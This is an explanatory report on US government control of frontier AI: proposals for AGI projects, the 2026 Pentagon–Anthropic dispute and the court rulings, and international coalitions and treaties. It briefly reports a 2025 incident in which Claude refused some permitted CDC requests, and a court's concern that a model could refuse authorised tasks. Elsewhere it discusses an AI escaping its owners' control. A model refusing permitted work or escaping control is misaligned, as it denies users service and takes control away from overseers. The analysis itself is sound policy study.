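Suppose the government took the lead with a pooled project and then let private companies compete again. With four and a half times as much compute as its nearest rival, the project would be about 13 months ahead if effective compute grew fourfold a year, or seven months ahead if it grew thirteenfold. These figures come from the same formula as the estimates of China's lag.

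A government project could not keep its lead on a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's. The four large technology companies would each spend an average of about $180 billion a year, compared with the government's $128 billion. Researchers would also take ideas back to the companies when they changed jobs. Unless the government kept paying far more or kept taking the companies' chips, privately funded projects would probably catch up within a few years.

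If the government continued to block private training runs, American companies could not catch up, but investors would have little reason to build more data centres. The government would then have to replace their money or offer them a share of the returns. Investors in Europe or the Gulf would have trouble building the data centres instead, because most advanced chips are subject to American export law.

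China is the more serious competitor. Concentrating American compute in one project would add about seven months to the lead over Chinese laboratories at the faster growth rate, and keeping the project secret would give those laboratories nothing new to distil. But a single project would also give Chinese intelligence a single target. Harris and Harris fear that China would let the Americans do most of the work, then steal the model and sabotage the project just before it succeeded. The American atomic monopoly ended after four years, despite much tighter secrecy than any AI company maintains now.

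Aschenbrenner expects the government to keep military uses of AGI and companies to return to civilian ones after the most dangerous period has passed. Boeing similarly used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. With AI, though, officials would have to decide which uses of a general-purpose model were military, and they could delay its release for as long as they thought the danger lasted.

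### The case for and against public ownership

Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever made, a company's chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command the nuclear arsenal. The armed forces could already seize power in the United States, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. The laboratories' special governance arrangements, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thinks a single project could pause for safety work, whereas competing companies would each fear falling behind.

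*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* replies that governments have usually left militarily important technology in private hands. Armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, yet the state is only a customer, and often not the largest one. Nationalising an industry is expensive and unnecessary for protecting secrets. A commenter on the piece answers that none of those industries had a bottleneck like uranium enrichment, whereas frontier AI has one in its enormous training clusters. That explains why a government could take control of AI more easily than of electricity, but it doesn't show that state ownership would be better than strict regulation.

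*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only making a forecast, because officials who come to believe a national race is inevitable are more likely to start one.

The strongest reason to doubt public ownership is that it transfers power to the government without dividing it, which could reduce the risk of an oligarchy of company owners but increase the risk of an autocracy. Competing companies can partly check one another, but a merged project has no domestic rival. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might gain more power than any leader in history. They suggest borrowing safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions. They would also protect whistleblowers and let overseers talk directly to researchers. But they acknowledge that secrecy would keep the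 controlling group small and that nobody has experience designing oversight for such a project.

Equity stakes are a more gradual form of public ownership. In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mainly in exchange for grants it had already promised, and did not take a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits, and the government could sell it later. But a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion, almost as much as a year of a Manhattan-sized project. The purchase would add no compute and give the government little say over what the company built.

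A "golden share" gives a government more control for less money because it carries a veto over specified decisions. The United States obtained one in US Steel in 2025. In an AI laboratory, such a share could let the government block a foreign sale or the release of a dangerous model. But a government that profits from a company, or sees it as a national champion, may be reluctant to regulate it or to let rivals overtake it. Officials could also use their veto to extract political favours. A small stake might therefore bring owners and officials closer without making either more answerable to the public.

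### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect themselves. These assumptions make racing attractive, but they also lead to three dangers.

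The first danger is war. If the Chinese government expected an American project to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to avoid a nuclear response. If it could steal the research instead, it might not need to attack, but then the United States would lose its lead. Better security against theft therefore increases the risk of attack. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but it would think so only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

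Second, the country that won might lose control of its own AI. A system able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying. It would also have to improve very quickly to open such a lead before others responded, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Third, even if the country kept control of the system, the few people in charge could use it against their own country. In the United States, they could end the democracy that victory was meant to protect. A race would encourage them to build the system quickly and in secret.

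Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so each side would need only a little trust in the other to hold back.

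That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each side would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think the winner would probably suffer too, but someone who believes that the United States could control a superintelligence and keep its democracy would choose a high one.

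Harris and Harris accept much of the danger but draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, private companies approaching superintelligence would also provoke theft and sabotage, so leaving the work to them would not avoid a conflict. They also argue that an American project could have democratic oversight, while a Chinese one would put Xi Jinping in control. None of the national security professionals they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they expect chips that could reliably verify an agreement to take years to develop. The interviewees' opinion is evidence of how hard it would be to win support for an agreement in Washington, but it does not show that racing is safer.

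Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in late 2026. The companies trying to build the most capable AI also sell their models to the public and use similar chips for both, so inspectors would have to watch the commercial laboratories and their data centres. A government project at a guarded desert site would be easier to identify but also easier to attack.

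## Washington's attempts to direct its own AI companies in 2026

Every plan for a government AGI project assumes that officials could get the laboratories to cooperate. In 2026 the US government had difficulty getting a single company to do so. It told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, threatened to force it to comply, and punished it when it refused. In September the government also began a gentler approach to the whole industry, based on voluntary promises.

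### Two clauses in a contract

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

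These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for how far AI could extend surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract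 for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

The Pentagon had the stronger position at this stage. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he could choose from many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic's main advantage was its model, which Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities".

### The ultimatum

At the end of that meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out in the order that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic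 as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two procurement laws.

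The boycott threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic feared the full set of sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it.

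In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower order. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's announcement had contained neither exception. A judge intervened after four weeks, and until then customers had to guess which version was true. The order could therefore do a lot of damage even though the government would not fully defend it.

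### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. The California case concerned a 2010 law on the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law did not give Hegseth the power to order a boycott.

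The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. It was dated three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. He repeated the warning to the court on 17 March, but a week later he warned only that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Anthropic showed that it had no access to models already on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before approving it.

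Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. Her First Amendment ruling relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's public statements about their motives, so a government that dropped a supplier quietly would be harder to challenge.

The government won the Washington case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. In its April decision, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement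 during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

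The two decisions are compatible because they apply different laws, but they also describe Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin treated them as contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. An incident in 2025 partly supports his concern. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the agency was not using Claude Gov, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

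Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

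For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still use it. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case anyway, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

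### What the government can compel

Both sides agree that the government may choose its suppliers, but forcing a company to supply something is a separate issue. The most obvious tool for that is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president compel companies to accept defence orders. President Biden also used the act in an October 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

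Commerce Department rules under the Act usually let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold the military a version of Claude without the two limits, and that the limits are part of its regular terms. The government could reply that the model is the same whether or not the contract includes them. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

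An order to retrain Claude would be harder to carry out, because developers cannot patch a model like ordinary software. To remove a refusal learned in training, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and its engineers could resign because the Act excludes contracts of employment. The Pentagon would also have to trust the result. If it fears that a willing supplier might tamper with a model, it has more reason to fear tampering by a supplier working under compulsion.

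Export law gives the government more control over chips than over models, especially since the November 2026 chip rule repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Emergency economic powers mainly cover dealings in which foreigners have an interest. If a president tried to seize a domestic laboratory without authorization from Congress, judges would probably turn to the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War.

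| Power | What it allows | Ruling involving an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Refusing or ending a contract | Lin left this power intact |
| 2010 procurement law | Excluding a supplier from national security systems | Unlawful as used against Anthropic |
| 2018 Supply Chain Security Act | Excluding a supplier from covered defence purchases | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
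| Defense Production Act | Compelling companies to take defence orders and directing supplies | None; Hegseth only threatened to use it |
| Export law | Requiring licences for sales abroad | None known |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking dealings with foreign interests | None known |

The courts have therefore examined the government's power to exclude an AI developer much more closely than its power to command one. Exclusion can frighten a company into obeying, but it is useless if the government needs the company's product and the company still refuses.

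### How much the government needed Anthropic

Officials behaved as if they needed Anthropic even while they were punishing it. On 4 March, the day the formal notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, at a time when American forces were using it in operations against Iran. It would be strange for the Pentagon to rely on Claude in a war if it suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

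Anthropic's position improved in April, when it announced Mythos and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Lin's order, Amodei had talks with senior White House officials on 17 April that Anthropic called productive, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. Lin's injunction allowed agencies to work with Anthropic again but did not require them to, and these agencies did so because they wanted the model.

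Competition between laboratories worked in the government's favour. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. When several laboratories have similar models, the government can drop one that refuses its terms and buy from another, so each laboratory has to consider what its rivals will accept. If only one laboratory had had a model that the military could not do without, Hegseth would have had to compromise or try to take control of it. Competition limits the power of laboratory owners, but it also makes it easier for officials to pressure each of them.

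Employees may be harder to pressure. A group of OpenAI and Google staff signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if the government gave their own laboratory an order they considered wrong.

The sanctions hurt Anthropic and gave its competitors a reason to be careful. By October, a court had allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon still did not have the agreement it had asked for, which would have let it use Claude for every lawful purpose.

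### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In an executive order the same day, he directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, as National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) explains.

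The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that under the accord, each company promised to set up strong internal controls to track what its AI can do, with a team to run them. Each would also work with independent outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise the team. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would face no penalty under it.

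On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the Force suggests that he sees AI mainly as a matter of national security.

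The companies are in the stronger position under the accord because they know much more about their models than the government does, and most of the checking is left to people they employ or hire. When the Force met them in early December, they agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. They also want the committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. If they miss those dates, the government will have to decide whether the accord matters enough to use its other powers. Trump may not want to use them, since he has dismissed warnings about losing control of AI and says that nobody can slow its development.

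An accord with no legal force can still have some influence on AI companies when the other party is a government that buys AI, licenses chip exports and can prosecute them. Anthropic signed while the Pentagon was excluding it from defence work. The company had argued for years that AI companies need outside checks, so it may have welcomed the terms, but it also had good reason to avoid another public fight with the president.

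### After the midterm elections

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The founding memo dates from 13 October, so the election did not prompt it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, deal with the Super Intelligence Force, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its main targets, according to the memo, are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies.

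Most of this protects American AI companies, but one provision could give officials more influence over them. If the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it before opening an AI investigation, bringing charges or settling a case. Advance notice could keep different offices from making conflicting demands of companies. It could also let a few senior appointees discourage cases against companies the administration likes and encourage cases against those it dislikes. There is no evidence so far that they have done either.

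On 3 December the task force issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) says the guidance emphasises limits on what AI systems may do without approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new crime, but it gives companies a reason to adopt controls like those in the accord, because prosecutors consider a company's precautions when deciding whether to charge it.

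The elections have so far changed the government's approach to American AI companies little. The administration still opposes Anthropic in court and relies on voluntary promises from the rest of the industry. Its most forceful new step, the chip rule, targets China's access to foreign data centres.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that national security claims cannot end judicial review. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders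 then cannot be sure what they will be able to do.

Michael gave the most worrying example in a statement to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If a commander needed a company's permission during an attack, the company would have real power over the operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the limits in its usage policy, but whoever grants exceptions to such limits still has power over the operations that need them.

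Amodei fears the government more. In a January essay, he called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs supporting Anthropic. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about AI as a reason to support the Pentagon.

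In this dispute, the government was a greater danger to Anthropic than Anthropic was to the government. The company refused to sell its product for two purposes and offered to help its customer leave, while the government tried to stop a large part of the American economy from dealing with the company. A company would have more power if the military could not replace its model, because its refusal would then amount to the veto Hegseth described.

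Allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Congress could write limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. Elected representatives would then set the rules that Hegseth and Amodei were fighting over. A more modest bill now in the Senate concerns how the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents.

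## Proposals for a coalition to build or restrain frontier AI

The US government struggled in 2026 to direct one domestic company, and it depends on allies that control many of the chokepoints in chipmaking. Some writers therefore want allies to build the most capable AI together. Others want the United States and China to agree not to build it yet.

### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. Dutch and East Asian companies would supply chips and the machines that make them. Britain and Canada would send researchers, and countries with cheap electricity, such as Canada and France, could supply power. The main data centres would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them.

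Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by funding, as in the International Monetary Fund. Any of these could cause deadlock or leave the United States in a minority, so he expects it to make the decisions after consulting the others. Allies could object, and could withdraw if the United States ignored them. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which countries that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

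The partnership would allow rival projects, but it would get first claim on the newest chips, and perhaps eventually the only claim, while everyone else in the member countries bought the previous generation. A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation. Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of theft. He thinks a joint project would still alarm Beijing less than a purely American one, because an American president would find it hard to keep a planned attack secret if several allies had to agree to it.

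Belfield ranks the allied project above a private or a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the high ranking for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with a project in which one member makes the decisions. China might also see little difference between an American project and an American-led one that denies it the same chips.

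### The Intelsat model

The research group Forethought uses Intelsat as a model. The United States and other countries founded this consortium in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Members invested money and received votes and revenue in proportion. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also required the support of other members holding at least 12.5%. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system, and the American share fell well below half.

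Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better precedent for AGI than the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does pure science. Satellites were commercially valuable and strategically important, as AGI would be. The United States was far enough ahead to have kept the system to itself, but it gained partners and customers by sharing ownership. Allies in an AGI project modelled on Intelsat would have votes and a share of the revenue, which partners in Belfield's proposal could not count on.

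Intelsat's members promised to consult one another before setting up satellites that might do the consortium significant economic harm. The United States also controlled the rockets. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Withholding chips could likewise lead other countries to develop their own, though a chip industry is harder to build than a rocket.

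Intelsat offers little guidance on cheating, because nobody can run a commercial satellite network in secret. A member of an AGI project could hide a training run much more easily.

### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute but cannot stay at the frontier alone. If they buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off or copy their data, but without it their economies and armies may fall behind. The *Blueprint* proposes that they train models together at a few shared sites, under managers who could act without waiting for every government to agree. Members might receive licences in proportion to what they contribute. The *Blueprint* leaves the voting rules to the founders and has no rules on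 cheating or leaving.

The plan looks weak because the European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI compute by the *Blueprint*'s figures, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Adding the other members of the G7 would help only a little. In Epoch AI's database of computing clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The database misses many chips, so the ratio of nearly fourteen to one is more useful than the totals.

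The funding gap is similar. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing. OpenAI's Stargate venture announced spending of more than $100 billion a year, a rate that would use up the European sum in about three months.

Europe's planned machines would narrow the gap. The EU intends to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, all five sites together could complete about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. With chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, the total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁷. The largest known training run in mid-2025 used roughly 4 × 10²⁶. If the record grows fourfold a year, it will be near 1.3 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2027, between three and eight times what the five sites could complete. On hardware alone, Europe would be 10 to 17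 months behind, even if the five distant sites could work as one computer and did nothing else.

Staying at the frontier would cost more each year. The *Blueprint* projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so the EU's present commitments would buy about one. That projection may be too low, since it also puts the most expensive training run of 2026 at $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

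The case for a coalition is stronger on staff. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, and citations do not measure skill at managing a huge training run. Pay is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since hiring a thousand people at the $350,000 that OpenAI pays junior researchers would cost $350 million a year, far less than the chips. It would be harder to persuade them that the project had enough compute to be worth joining.

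Present commitments would therefore probably leave the bridge powers a year or more behind the leaders. Chinese laboratories stay closer than that with limited compute, partly by copying what the leaders release, and a European project could do some of this too. Abecassis and colleagues object that the leaders may stop releasing anything worth copying. A year-old model could still be valuable to a government that feared losing access to all newer ones.

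A more serious difficulty is that the project would run on American chips, which the US government can refuse to license. The project's members could threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines or Asian chips in return. Belfield thinks this threat gives allies some bargaining power, but doubts they would carry it out, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China.

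### Agreements to wait

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it in an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team. The two countries would ban any rapid burst of automated AI research, and would later admit every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

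Plan A would require laboratories to publish their research so that weaker countries and companies could catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he considers a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible in itself. Compute would continue to grow, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A would therefore require data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if it collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to arrange this. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's machines, or the Americans could build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without starting a world war.

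The AI Futures team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed his own estimate at least once. He sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter treaty, intended to stop AI progress for decades if necessary. Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used for R1. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

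The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods make a fixed limit on compute weaker every year. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ does today, which is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4.

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, each with a veto, and could amend the text without the other members' consent. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a project if it had credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

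| | Allied partnership | Intelsat model | Bridge-power project | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, allies, companies | US and allies, open to others | Mid-sized AI powers | US and China, then other AI and chip countries | US and China, then all willing states |
| Contributions | Money, chips, staff, power | Money, in return for shares | Money, compute, staff, data | Limits on own companies, open research | Limits on training and research |
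| Decisions | US, after consultation | Votes by investment | Left to founders | Each government for its own companies | US and China, each with a veto |
| Restraint on outsiders | First claim on new chips | Limits on competing systems | None | Chip tracking | Export controls, sanctions, force |
| Detection of cheating | Audits and a chip registry | Little need with satellites | No rules | Checks on declared data centres | Inspectors, intelligence, whistleblowers |
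| Exit | Members may withdraw | Notice | No rules | Destruction of new data centres if the deal fails | 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters |

### Could anyone check?

Inspectors would start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, frontier AI needs them. The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared building. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

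*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Article VII* of another version of the draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared task on their own machines and check whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this method on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

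According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The remaining 1% could still matter. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, and 1% of that is 270,000. Anyone who gathered that much compute could pass the treaty's limit in under three hours. Some hidden chips are tolerable under Plan A because the open projects would keep advancing and stay ahead of a secret one. Under the treaty, the open projects would not advance, so a fairly small secret project could overtake them.

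The treaty's inspection rules are also weak. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its spies to monitor the other. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects verification to be most politically difficult for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because no army wants a rival to examine them.

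### Why coalitions break up

Each member of a joint project has an incentive to let the others pay. Suppose ten countries each contribute $2 billion and each gain $4 billion. A country that keeps its money saves $2 billion, and if the project shrinks by a tenth, it loses only $0.4 billion of benefit. Licensing the model only to contributors removes this incentive, but it returns if the model is released openly. Agreements to restrain AI development have no such remedy, since a country that keeps building still benefits from the others' restraint.

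The strongest member may also leave once it has what it wanted. The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, after British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb. In Belfield's partnership, the data centres and the models would be on American soil. Allies could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but they could not take back the chips they had already supplied. If AI had begun to automate research, those chips might be enough for the United States to continue without them. The draft treaty has the same problem with both its leading members, because each could veto a finding that it had cheated, and the other would then have to accept the breach or use force against a nuclear power.

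Sharing causes disputes even among members who intend to stay. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar problem, which better inspection technology would not solve. Kokotajlo answers that an AI its owners cannot control threatens them too, so the leading country has a reason to stop that it never had with the atomic bomb. That argument will persuade only governments that share his view of the danger.

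### One Western project or several

Forethought has also examined whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Merging would end the race between American companies, which could give developers more time for safety work. One project would be easier to guard than several, and with pooled compute it might gain a longer lead over China.

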